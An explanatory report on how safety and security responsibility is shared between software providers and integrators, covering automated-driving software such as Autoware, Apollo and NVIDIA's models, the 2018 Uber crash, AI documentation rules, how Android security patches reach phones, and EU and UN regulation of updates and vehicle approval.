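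Tests of how Autoware responds when another vehicle cuts in have produced conflicting results. Autoware failed in the 2025 Michigan results and in the Japanese tests, but passed all 36 cases in Liu and colleagues' 2026 results. The tests used different speeds and distances, and perhaps different software versions, so an integrator cannot conclude from any one of them that Autoware is generally safe or unsafe in cut-ins. A safety manual would have to state the software version, speeds and gaps for which its claim holds.

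Openness did help in one respect. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. They reported the fault to its developers, who fixed it. Every integrator can now use the fix, although nobody had a duty to look for the fault.

### Apollo and NVIDIA's driving models

In *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, Tabani and colleagues measured the code of Baidu's Apollo against the standard's recommendations for software design, implementation and testing. They did so because much driving software comes from the mainstream market, where developers do not write for safety-critical products.

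A later study examined the design of Apollo 7.0's perception system for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. Its data, published as *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), include a description of the road, an analysis of what could go wrong on it, and the resulting safety goals. In the finished study, the researchers derived 58 safety requirements and judged that Apollo's design met 38. It met all the requirements for conventional software but failed most of those specific to machine learning.

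This is essentially the integrator's half of the ISO method, and it took a team of researchers to do it for less than four kilometres of road. They examined only the design, and a system whose design meets a requirement may still fail to detect a car.

NVIDIA's open driving models come with more documentation, though not a safety manual. *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the description published with a 34-billion-parameter model in August 2026, specifies the model's inputs. The model takes four frames from each of six cameras and predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. To answer questions about a scene, it needs a different set of six cameras. NVIDIA has tested it on only one type of processor, the H100.

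These details work as assumptions of use, because an integrator can check whether its cameras and processors match. But the description gives no top speed, no distance at which the model reliably detects a pedestrian and no rate of dangerous errors, so an engineer could not fill in the stopping-distance formula from it. NVIDIA leaves that work to integrators, who must test the model with data from their own use, first in parts and then in the complete system.

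NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes Alpamayo models as teachers that run in the cloud. Integrators can use them to train smaller "student" models, which then run in vehicles. NVIDIA has not tested these student models, and they may lack some of the teacher's abilities.

The more novel contribution is the model's written explanation of each driving decision. NVIDIA offers these explanations for use in safety validation, including work under ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles. They could help an engineer investigate a strange manoeuvre, but they are weaker evidence of safety because a model can give a plausible reason for a decision it reached in some other way.

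### Uber's modified Volvo

Integrators can also remove protection that the original manufacturer supplied. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

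Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which left ample time to stop. The car was travelling at 45 mph, fast enough to cover about 113 metres in that time. With the one-second delay and 5 m/s² deceleration of the earlier example, it would have needed about 61 metres to stop.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it recognised that a crash was imminent, Uber's design did not let it brake hard to reduce the impact, because Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to do that. The operator was looking down towards her phone until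 about a second before the crash, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off when its own system was driving because Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors, IEEE Spectrum reported. The NTSB found that switching them off without fully replacing their capabilities removed a layer of protection. Investigators said Volvo's system would probably have prevented the death, according to the Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test*. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as one contributing factor.

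Uber may have had a good engineering reason to prevent interference between Volvo's safety functions and its own driving system. But anyone who removes a safety function should record what that function did and show what now does the same job. Uber relied on a human to stay attentive instead, and the NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised how easily people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's functions available while its own system was driving, which suggests that the interference could be solved.

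### What AI developers tell integrators

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give integrators documentation that helps them understand a model's capabilities and limits. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be built into, its acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the tools needed for integration, and information about the training data.

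The information that the law requires providers to give integrators mostly covers how to connect the model and does not include test results. Providers of the most capable models must document their evaluations for the regulator, but the law does not require them to share the results with integrators. Many free and open-source models are exempt from even the basic requirements, so firms that build on them may receive the least help with safety work, even though they have the greatest need to do their own.

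An integrator can learn a good deal about a model's general weaknesses from its system card, a report that the developer publishes with a new model. System cards usually cover tests of dangerous capabilities, harmful answers, factual errors and resistance to manipulation. However, the developer runs these tests with its own settings and safeguards, and an integrator may use different ones. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) advised users to take precautions that suit their application, such as human review or avoiding high-stakes uses. This is good advice, but integrators still have to decide how much review is enough.

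### Can a general-purpose model have assumptions of use?

The developer of a model with thousands of possible uses could still state assumptions for some of them. Under the ISO method, a supplier chooses some uses and states what must be true for its claims to hold there. Microchip publishes a safety manual for its chips without knowing every product that will contain them. A model developer could do the same for transcribing English medical dictation, for example, and publish an error rate for recordings of a stated quality.

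The greater difficulty is that most uses of a language model have no specification like a chip's. Microchip's engineers can define a wrong calculation and look for ways it might happen, but nobody has an equivalent definition of a wrong answer to every question a patient might ask a chatbot.

Exhaustive testing is also impossible for a model that accepts free text, because there is no list of configurations to work through. A chip has such a list, though working through it is laborious when the chip has many settings. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) explains that a chip supplier should verify a safety element in all its possible configurations or justify any gap.

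Unused functions are another problem. ISO 26262 accepts a component with functions the integrator does not need, as long as the integrator can ensure they stay off. A bank that uses a general-purpose model to answer questions about accounts does not need the model to give medical advice, but the bank cannot delete that ability as it might delete a block of code. It can only filter the model's output and instruct the model to refuse, and either measure may fail.

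Developers can still state useful conditions that an integrator can check, such as which languages they tested, which safety filter must remain on, what tools the model may control and whether a person must approve its actions. These conditions are at best necessary, not sufficient. In the stopping-distance example, an engineer who satisfies every assumption can calculate that the vehicle will stop in time, but an integrator that keeps the filter on and employs a reviewer has to measure, rather than calculate, how many dangerous answers still reach customers in its own product.

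### Failures between components

Even accurate documentation for each component may miss dangers that arise when firms combine the components. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this process a cascade. In their hypothetical example, an employee's passing stress becomes a formal workplace case. The employee tells the company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service classifies all this as a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply.

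Each component in this example may have done roughly what its maker intended. The database found relevant messages, and the classifier may have been cautious for good reasons. But the database's maker could not see how the classifier would interpret the messages, and the classifier's maker did not know that its answer would start a formal process. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that some risks arise when several firms' technologies interact, and may not appear until someone uses the finished system.

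Neumann and Singh's example is hypothetical, and they do not measure how often cascades cause harm. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) provides firmer evidence from simulated tests of Apollo's driving software. In these tests, the perception software detected a pedestrian and the planning software took her into account. Perception then lost her for a few frames, so the planner chose a new path as if she were not there. When perception found her again, it was too late to avoid a collision.

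A perception component that misses a pedestrian in only a few frames might score very well when tested alone, and so might a planner that avoids every obstacle reported to it. Together they can cause a crash if the planner drops an obstacle as soon as perception loses it. Uber's system in Tempe had a related fault, which erased the pedestrian's past movement when the label changed. A safety manual could prevent this type of failure by stating the longest detection gap the planner can tolerate. Such a limit is much harder to write for components that exchange ordinary language, because almost any content can pass between them.

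Neumann and Singh criticise auditors for testing either the model alone or the finished application without examining its components. Testing the finished application is still the best check an integrator has, because it covers the combination that customers will use. But it may reveal a harmful result without showing which component caused it, so nobody knows who should fix the problem. Integrators therefore also need records of what each component received and produced. Open weights do not provide these records, because the filters, databases and instructions around an open model can all remain secret.

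### How modular work affects developers

Engineers divide software into modules so that each person can work on one part without understanding all the others. This makes large systems possible, but it may also weaken people's sense of responsibility for the result. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) describes the 27 interviews that Brown cites, whose participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects.

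Participants furthest from a finished product felt least responsible. One researcher had developed a general way to optimise AI models. He called its uses "potentially endless" and could think of no misuse specific to his work. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from open-source parts did not take full responsibility for those parts and expected the client who deployed the service to deal with any bias.

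People closer to customers saw the dangers more clearly but did not always want to deal with them. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual reality products for the defence industry was glad to have programme managers between him and the users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the likely result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another.

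Widder and Nafus recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, so their interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews do explain why simply asking developers to consider every possible harm may achieve little. An engineer who builds a general tool can do nothing and truthfully reply that nobody could foresee all its uses.

The ISO method is also modular, but it makes that reply harder to give because the supplier must name at least one use and state what work it has left to others. The translation engineer, for example, could have listed the languages and types of text he had tested and said that he had not checked the output for bias. His client would then have known that someone still had to check it.

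## How Android security fixes reach phones

Safety documentation helps an integrator before its product goes on sale, but many flaws are found only after the faulty code is running on millions of devices. Android has the longest public record of how a platform provider and its integrators share the work of replacing that code. Google writes most of the fixes for Android's core code but cannot install them itself on most phones.

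### From a flaw to an installed fix

On 2 March 2026 Google announced a fix for CVE-2026-0047, a flaw in Android's framework, which is the layer of software that apps rely on. The flaw could give a program already on the phone powers it should not have. In its March bulletin, Google (2026) rated the flaw as critical and noted that an attack would need no action from the phone's owner.

Google's security staff look for flaws in Android. They also take reports from academics, phone makers and the maintainers of other open-source projects, according to older Google documentation. The staff then confirm each flaw, rate its severity, and write and test a patch.

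Google then keeps the patch private at first. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) explains that publishing it immediately would reveal the flaw to attackers while phone makers were still preparing their updates. Google sends its partners a private bulletin and promises them at least a month's notice before the public one. Other firms have to wait for the public source code, according to XDA Developers. In March 2026, Google added links to that code two days after it published the public bulletin.

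Each phone maker merges the patch into its own version of Android, adds fixes for its own software and runs the compatibility tests. This is a lot of work for a company with many products. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues) counts 402 Samsung devices in about 1,400 models. Counting every combination of model, country and mobile carrier, it estimates that Samsung has to prepare about 20,000 variations of each update.

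Carriers usually also test and approve updates for phones sold under their own brands. Phone makers send updates for their other phones directly to the owners, who still have to install them.

Chip makers write the fixes for flaws in their own parts, and often they do not publish the code. The March 2026 bulletin lists 49 such flaws in parts from Arm, Imagination Technologies, MediaTek, Qualcomm and Unisoc, including many in modems. A phone maker without access to a chip's source code cannot itself repair a flaw in it, however urgent.

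| Step | Who does the work | What can stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming and patching the flaw | Google, or the chip maker for its own parts | A backlog of reports, or closed code that only the chip maker can change |
| Advance notice | Google | A patch that misses one private bulletin waits for the next |
| Public bulletin | Google | Google may hold a less urgent fix for a later bulletin |
| Adapting and testing the update | The phone maker | Too many models, or a policy of updating some of them less often |
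| Carrier approval | The carrier, for phones it sells under its own brand | The carrier's own changes and tests |
| Installation | The phone's owner | The maker releases the update in stages, or the owner postpones it |

Because chip fixes take longer, Google gives most bulletins two "patch levels", which are dates that a phone displays in its settings. A phone showing 1 March 2026 must have that month's fixes for Android's general code, and one showing 5 March must also have the fixes for the kernel and for its particular chips. Acar and colleagues found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the earlier level, while Google used the later one on its own Pixel phones. An owner who checks the date may therefore think a phone is fully up to date when it lacks the latest chip fixes.

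### How Treble and Mainline moved update control

Google has redesigned Android twice to shorten this process. In older versions, makers mixed Android's general code with code for a particular chip. When Google changed the general code, the chip maker often had to revise its drivers before the phone maker could begin its own work.

Project Treble, which Google introduced with Android 8 in 2017, separated the general Android system from the chip-specific code. The chip-specific code sits behind a fixed interface, which the Vendor Test Suite checks, so a phone maker can replace the general system without changing the chip code. This makes the phone maker less dependent on the chip maker, but the phone maker still decides when to send out an update.

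Project Mainline, introduced with Android 10 in 2019, split parts of Android into modules that Google can update through its Play services, much as it updates an app. Fixes to these modules do not pass through the phone maker or the carrier. Acar and colleagues counted 25 such modules.

In the March 2026 bulletin, 11 of the 46 flaws listed in Android's framework and system code were in Mainline modules. One of the 11 was the bulletin's most severe flaw, a fault in the code that decodes media files. It could let a remote attacker run programs on a phone without any action by the owner. Google could send a fix for this flaw directly to suitable phones, but it had to rely on phone makers to deliver the fix for CVE-2026-0047.

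Mainline does not cover chip makers' closed code or a phone maker's own additions, and it does not help forks that lack Google's services. Within its modules, it gives the job of repair to Google, which wrote the code and can fix it for everyone. However, Google can now change software on phones whose makers have not tested the change on their hardware. A bad update could therefore cause trouble on many brands at once, and it would be unfair to blame the phone makers for it.

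### How long updates take

The most detailed study of the whole chain, *Deploying Android Security Updates* by Jones, Yen and colleagues, covers the years before Mainline had much effect. It compares the dates of Google's bulletins with those of 1,953 update announcements from the four largest US carriers between August 2015 and December 2019, covering 274 models from 25 makers. To find out when people installed the updates, it uses 152 million anonymised requests that phones sent to an American social network in 2019.

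Makers and carriers together took a median of 24 days after the bulletin to release an update, and phones took another 11 days to install it. The 11-day figure probably overstates owners' delay. Makers often release updates in batches, and the researchers could not see an installation on the day it happened because people in the data logged in only about every six days.

The 24 days also exclude the roughly one month before the bulletin when makers already knew about the flaws from Google. Counting from Google's notice, a typical update took nearly two months to become available. Jones and colleagues mention that most exploits appear within two weeks of a flaw's publication, so attackers often had time to use one before the update was ready.

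Treble helped somewhat. Updates took an average of 19 days to reach phones with Treble, seven days less than for other phones. Phones with Treble were newer, which might explain part of the difference, although the researchers found that a model's age had little effect on delay. Makers and carriers generally did not release updates any faster when the flaws were more severe.

Acar and colleagues studied cheaper and older phones as well as flagships. They collected about 367,000 official update records for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google, covering 97 countries from 2014 to 2023. About 97% of the records came from Samsung, so the study is much stronger evidence about Samsung than about the others. One author worked at Google.

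Samsung typically starts an expensive phone on monthly updates and later moves it to quarterly and then twice-yearly ones. The researchers compared devices that had completed each stage:

| Samsung's promised schedule | Average number of updates | Median time between updates | Average delay after Google's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 33 | 30 days | 25 days |
| Quarterly | 9 | 53 days | 42 days |
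| Twice a year | 4 | 91 days | 62 days |

Samsung phones on quarterly and twice-yearly schedules got updates more often than those labels promised, but each update also took longer to arrive. Owners on these slower schedules therefore wait both for the next update to come due and for Samsung to finish it. Owners of some models waited as long as 300 days for an update while Samsung still listed those models as supported.

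Xiaomi and Oppo had short average update delays, at 32 and 35 days, but the average Xiaomi device received only three updates over 170 days, compared with 16.5 over 757 days for Samsung. A maker can have a short average delay simply because it stops sending updates before its phones become old and harder to update, so a regulator that measured only delay would reward makers for stopping early.

*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 567,000 records, 904 devices, six makers and 98 countries, with data up to 2024. It again found notable differences between makers, device types and regions.

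### Is fragmentation to blame?

Fragmentation, meaning the large number of makers, models, carriers and modified versions of Android, makes updates expensive, as Samsung's 20,000 variations suggest. People in the industry often blame it for slow updates. But if it were the whole explanation, a maker would be about equally slow with all phones of similar complexity, and carriers would add a great deal of delay.

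Carriers may cause long delays in particular cases, but they are not the main reason that Samsung's updates are late. During monthly support, updates took an average of 29 days to reach Samsung phones tied to a carrier and 26 days to reach other Samsung phones. Jones and colleagues found that some carrier-locked models received updates sooner than unlocked ones.

Samsung's own priorities appear to matter more, since Google had published the same fixes for everyone. Among Samsung phones on monthly support, those in Luxembourg, Russia, Switzerland, Uzbekistan and India received about 38 updates, with delays of around 20 days. Phones in Honduras, Costa Rica, Paraguay, Ecuador and Jamaica received 15 to 17 updates over a similar period, with delays of around 50 days. Samsung may sell a different mix of models in those countries, which could explain part of the gap.

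Most versions of the Galaxy Z Fold3, an expensive folding phone on Samsung's monthly list, received their updates, but four versions sold in the United States received none for almost ten months. The researchers matched those four to 142 known flaws, six of them critical. Samsung was updating other versions of the same phone, so it is hard to blame Google or the chip maker for the delay.

Google's Pixels are a useful comparison because Google writes Android, makes the phones and sells only a few models. In Acar and colleagues' data, every Pixel received monthly updates without delay. More recently, the Pixel 6 and 7 seem to have moved to quarterly updates, according to Android Central's *Google's February Android update confirms a big shift for older Pixels*, although Google had not announced the change. If so, even a maker with hardly any fragmentation may choose to update older phones less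 often.

The best defence of the fragmentation theory is that fragmentation delays updates indirectly. A company that has to prepare thousands of variations may put its cheaper phones on a slower schedule because it cannot afford a faster one. Deng and colleagues attribute delays to both fragmentation and problems specific to each maker. This seems right, because fragmentation determines how much an update costs, but the maker decides which customers to spend the money on.

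Every phone eventually stops receiving security updates, and known flaws then accumulate. Acar and colleagues estimated that an average device without updates would be exposed to 76 known flaws within three months and 382 within two years. They matched flaws to each phone's Android version and chip without testing the phones, so some of the flaws may not have been usable in practice, though an attacker needs only one that is. According to figures cited in *Google issues Android security updates* (Arntz, 2026), roughly four in ten Android devices were running Android 12 or earlier in 2025. Google's October 2026 fixes covered only Android 14 and later.

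### What Google changed in 2025 and 2026

For ten years Google published a full security bulletin every month. Google (2018) recommended that makers also update their phones monthly, and described an update every 90 days as the minimum for basic security. Many makers never managed to update all their models monthly.

In July 2025 Google moved the full bulletin to March, June, September and December. Android Enterprise Community's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025), a notice on Google's forum for business customers, explains that bulletins in the other months would contain only urgent flaws, such as those attackers were already using. Google would hold the remaining fixes for the next quarterly bulletin, but phone makers could ship them earlier. The July 2025 bulletin listed no flaws, August's listed six and September's listed 119.

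A good argument for this is that makers were treating critical and minor flaws alike, so a short list of urgent ones might persuade them to act faster. A maker that could not handle twelve large updates a year might manage four.

The drawback is a longer period in which many people know about a flaw that most phones still have. Google still promises partners "at least a month" of notice in its bulletins, but Android Authority reported that phone makers now learn of the flaws in a quarterly bulletin several months ahead. GrapheneOS, a project that maintains a security-focused version of Android, puts the gap at two to four months. Tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can see the private bulletins, according to Android Authority, which makes a leak conceivable. OSnews' *Google decides to significantly harm Android security to please lazy OEMs* called the extension from one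 month to three "absolutely insane".

Attackers may not need a leak. Once one maker ships a fix early, a skilled attacker can compare its new software with the old and work out what changed, while phones from slower makers still have the flaw. GrapheneOS reports that members of its community have made such comparisons and identified the changes. Google lets makers name an early fix by its CVE number, according to its forum notice, whereas Android Authority reported that makers must not publish details. Withholding details would make little difference to someone who can read the software itself.

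By a rough calculation, a fix could take nearly five months to reach a phone after Google tells makers about the flaw. This assumes that Google tells them three months before the bulletin. Samsung's average delay for a phone on quarterly updates was 42 days, and the median American phone then took another 11 days to install an update. These figures come from different years and Samsung could now ship the fix early, so the total is only an illustration. Nobody appears to have measured whether the new schedule has made phones safer, and even Deng and colleagues' data end before it began.

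Google also publishes source code less often. It announced on Android's developer site that from 2026 it will release code only in the second and fourth quarters. Until then it had published code almost at the same time as each new release, according to heise online's *Android*, although the code for one release in September 2025 came two months late.

Reports conflict on whether Google still publishes the source code for monthly Android security updates. Android Authority reported in September 2025 that Google would stop releasing it. But in its October 2025 bulletin, Google (2025) promised source patches within 48 hours, and heise online reports that Google still publishes monthly security patches on a separate branch of the code. Both accounts may be partly true if Google publishes code for the flaws in each bulletin but withholds fixes that phone makers have already received for later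 bulletins. Either way, developers of independent Android versions must wait longer for part of the code unless they have access to the private bulletins.

Google may also be giving its own phones an advantage. In September 2026, GrapheneOS complained that Pixels had received fixes to standard Android code that were missing from both the public bulletin and the private patches for other makers. *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start* (Rudra, 2026) reports that those makers would have to wait until December. GrapheneOS would benefit from faster access to Google's code, and its complaint does not establish Google's motive. But a provider that competes with its own integrators should be able to explain why its products get fixes three months before theirs.

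Google may already be departing from the new schedule. The September 2026 bulletin fixed 180 flaws and October's fixed 25, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 in *2026年10月のAndroidセキュリティ情報が公開* (2026). The 2025 plan reserved November for urgent flaws, but that month's bulletin fixed 216, according to *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026). Either Google thought that over 200 flaws could not wait until December, or it has loosened the plan.

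AI may be part of the reason. GrapheneOS writes that Google now finds most Android flaws itself, largely with AI, and that the volume has overwhelmed the company. GrapheneOS also reports that Google will send most fixes for the flaws it finds itself only to the newest versions of Android. AI can make finding flaws much faster, but phone makers' testing takes as long as before. Quarterly batches make little sense if each one contains fixes for hundreds of flaws that attackers could find with the same tools.

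### When a phone maker creates the flaw

Two cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, concerned software that Google had not written, so faster patches from Google would not have helped.

In 2013 the FTC accused HTC America of introducing security flaws when it customised Android for its phones. Android normally makes an app ask for permission before it uses the microphone. HTC had installed a voice recorder that held this permission but had not stopped other apps from using the recorder, so a malicious app could record the owner without asking. HTC had also left logging software insecure and included a program that could install apps outside Android's usual process.

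The FTC alleged that HTC had not trained its engineers properly in security, had not tested the software for such flaws and had no adequate way of receiving reports from outside researchers. HTC settled and agreed to release patches for millions of devices, set up a security programme and accept independent assessments every two years for 20 years. It made sense to put the duty on HTC, because HTC had chosen to make the changes and only HTC knew exactly what they were.

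BLU Products, a Florida company that sold inexpensive Android phones, hired a Chinese firm, ADUPS, to deliver updates to its phones. According to the FTC's 2018 complaint against BLU, ADUPS's software sent the full contents of text messages, call records, contact lists and location data to servers in China without the owners' knowledge.

The practice became public in November 2016. BLU told customers that ADUPS had stopped it, but the FTC alleged that BLU let ADUPS's software keep running on older phones without adequate oversight and had failed to check ADUPS's security practices properly. BLU's settlement likewise required a security programme and 20 years of outside assessments.

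An update service needs deep access to a phone to replace its software, and that access also makes it well suited to spying. A firm that hands update control to a supplier should therefore examine that supplier more carefully than the maker of a calculator app. BLU remained responsible even though ADUPS had written the code.

Neither settlement included a fine, and neither company admitted the allegations. Both cases came after the phones were on sale, which is a weakness of relying on a general law against unfair and deceptive practices. Google (2020) has since started a programme to disclose flaws it finds in its partners' phones and press for repairs. Disclosure can embarrass a careless maker, but the maker still has to write and distribute the fix.

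### European deadlines for updates

The European Union has begun to set rules in advance. Its ecodesign rules for smartphones and tablets, Regulation 2023/1670, have applied since 20 June 2025 to products that companies place on the EU market. Their main purpose is to make devices last longer, but they also cover software updates.

A maker that provides operating system updates must offer them free of charge for at least five years after it stops placing the model on the market. For a model sold from 2025 to 2027, the period would run until at least 2032. That is much longer than the support that Acar and colleagues recorded for most phones. However, the rule applies "if" the maker provides updates. Read literally, it would not require a maker that never issued updates to start doing so, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

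The regulation also gives a maker four months to deliver a security update and six months to deliver one that adds features. Both periods start when the source code of the update to the underlying operating system becomes public. If nobody publishes the source code, they start when the operating system's provider releases the update, or when it appears on another product of the same brand.

The four-month deadline is generous. Samsung's average delay was 62 days even for phones on its slowest schedule, so the deadline should affect only the worst cases, such as the models that waited 300 days. It also starts only when the source code is published. If makers learn of a flaw three months before then, they could leave it unpatched for seven months and still comply.

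Another weakness of this starting point is that Google decides when to publish Android's source code, and so indirectly decides when every other maker's deadline begins. A platform provider that publishes later gives the firms that build on its platform more time under the law, even though the flaw is no less dangerous in the meantime. Counting from the day the maker received a usable patch would be fairer to phone owners, but regulators would need access to Google's private notices to enforce it. It is also unclear how the deadline applies to a chip maker's code, which has no public source and does not come from the operating system's provider.

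### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with software that can connect to a network or another device. It excludes vehicles covered by EU type-approval rules. The Act makes the manufacturer of the finished product responsible for its security, including the security of any free components from other developers.

A manufacturer must check third-party components with due diligence before it uses them. If it finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the maintainer and fix the flaw in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the relevant code with the maintainer. Ordinary open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require none of this. Reporting matters because a flaw that one integrator finds usually affects all the others, and they may never hear of it unless the maintainer does.

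The Act also requires manufacturers to handle security flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. They may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws. If a phone maker was told privately about a flaw months before shipping a new phone that contains it, the company might find it hard to argue that the flaw was not "known", though it is uncertain how regulators will treat this.

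The duties begin in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products already on the market. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027 and cover products that go on sale from then on. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

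The rules are lighter for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but does not sell it as a product. Stewards are typically non-profit foundations. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain exploited flaws and incidents, but it cannot be fined under the Act. Volunteers who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties as manufacturers.

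This division makes sense for a small foundation. If it faced the same penalties as Samsung for code it gives away, it might stop publishing. The manufacturer earns money from the product, knows where it will use the code and can pay someone to maintain it.

The same reasoning does not excuse Google. The Act's preamble treats free software as commercial if its supplier uses it as a platform to earn money from other services, which describes Android well. Google is clearly the manufacturer of its Pixel phones, and it would probably have difficulty claiming to be only a steward of the Android code on other companies' phones. Even if Google were also found to be a manufacturer, Samsung and Xiaomi could not leave fixes uninstalled, because each remains responsible for the phones it sells.

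## Approval, updates and recalls of driving software

Cars fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they already have their own safety law, which divides responsibility much more simply. One named firm, usually the vehicle's manufacturer, answers to the regulator for the whole vehicle, whoever wrote the software. A carmaker cannot refuse to deal with a braking fault because a supplier wrote the code, though it can take the matter up with the supplier afterwards.

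The regulator therefore always knows which firm to contact. But the named firm may not know enough about the software to answer, so the arrangement works only if the firm can get information and fixes from the people who wrote the software.

### Type approval and software updates

Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which a public authority checks a representative vehicle before the manufacturer may sell that model. The manufacturer must then build every other vehicle of that type to match. Software updates complicate this because a manufacturer can change how thousands of approved cars steer or brake years after the authority examined one of them.

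UN Regulation 156, which dates from 2021, covers how manufacturers handle software updates. The original text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires manufacturers to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for checking, recording and delivering updates. An approval authority assesses the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can check the manufacturer again at any time and withdraw the certificate.

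Suppose a carmaker wants to release an update that makes its lane-keeping system steer harder in bends. It must first identify the cars that will receive the update and confirm that the update suits their last known hardware and software. It must also find out which other systems depend on the steering software. Then it must assess whether the update changes anything the authority approved, whether it adds a function the car did not have, and whether the old test results still cover the car. The carmaker records its answers, along with the purpose of the update, the software versions before and after, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

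Steering has its own UN rule, Regulation 79, so this update would probably affect the car's approval. The carmaker would have to notify the authority, which could accept that the car still complies or require a new test report. Many manufacturers give the software behind each approval an identification number, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. If the update led to a new or extended approval, the carmaker would have to change that number. The UN forum has since adopted a revision of the rules on these numbers, according to *UN R156*, a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

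If a wireless update fails partway through, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must be able to tell the owner beforehand what the update will change.

An update to the music player would normally need a record but no notification. The manufacturer decides this itself, which is a weakness because a firm in a hurry may decide that a change to the brakes is minor. India has a similar rule, and ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024) notes that the authorities can check such decisions later, particularly when a manufacturer chose not to notify them. Android phone makers also run their own tests, but a carmaker risks more by cheating because it needs the certificate to get new models approved.

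None of these steps depends on who wrote the steering code. If a supplier regards its code as a trade secret, the supplier or the carmaker must still give the authority enough information, in confidence, to do its checks. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, the companion rule on cybersecurity, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. They must show that they manage the risks from their suppliers, and the agency points to contracts as one way to do this.

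### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life. It must also show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting on their performance.

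These rules are not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The draft, Regulation 185, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules object. That seems unlikely. More than half of the 62 parties took part in the June vote and all of those supported the draft, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report on CTV News.

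Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one country can sell in the others. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same technical rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is still working on voluntary guidance for automated driving and that its request for comments runs until July 2027.

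Officials are already discussing whether one firm should have to hold the whole approval. In October 2026 the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency submitted a paper on approving a driving system as a "separate technical unit". Regulators already approve tyres, glazing and lights separately from the car, which divides responsibility between the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, separate approval could save a driving-software company from repeating the assessment for every type of vehicle. But the paper warns that the requirements are hard to split, that firms may withhold information, and that legal responsibility may become unclear. It suggests that the firms share the safety management requirements and that validation still take place in vehicles.

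The paper is right to keep the tests in vehicles, because a perception component that is safe in one car may be dangerous in another that brakes more gently. A tyre, by contrast, has a load limit and a speed rating that any carmaker can read.

Driving systems that consist of one large AI model are also harder to approve. Japan pointed out at the same meeting that outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to consider whether old test results still cover an updated car. After retraining the whole model, the manufacturer may have to conclude that none of them do. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how the manufacturer trains, tests and monitors its models, so that a new version would not need a new approval. This would allow much faster updates, but the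 authority would know more about the company's procedures than about the model in use on the road.

### The British self-driving entity

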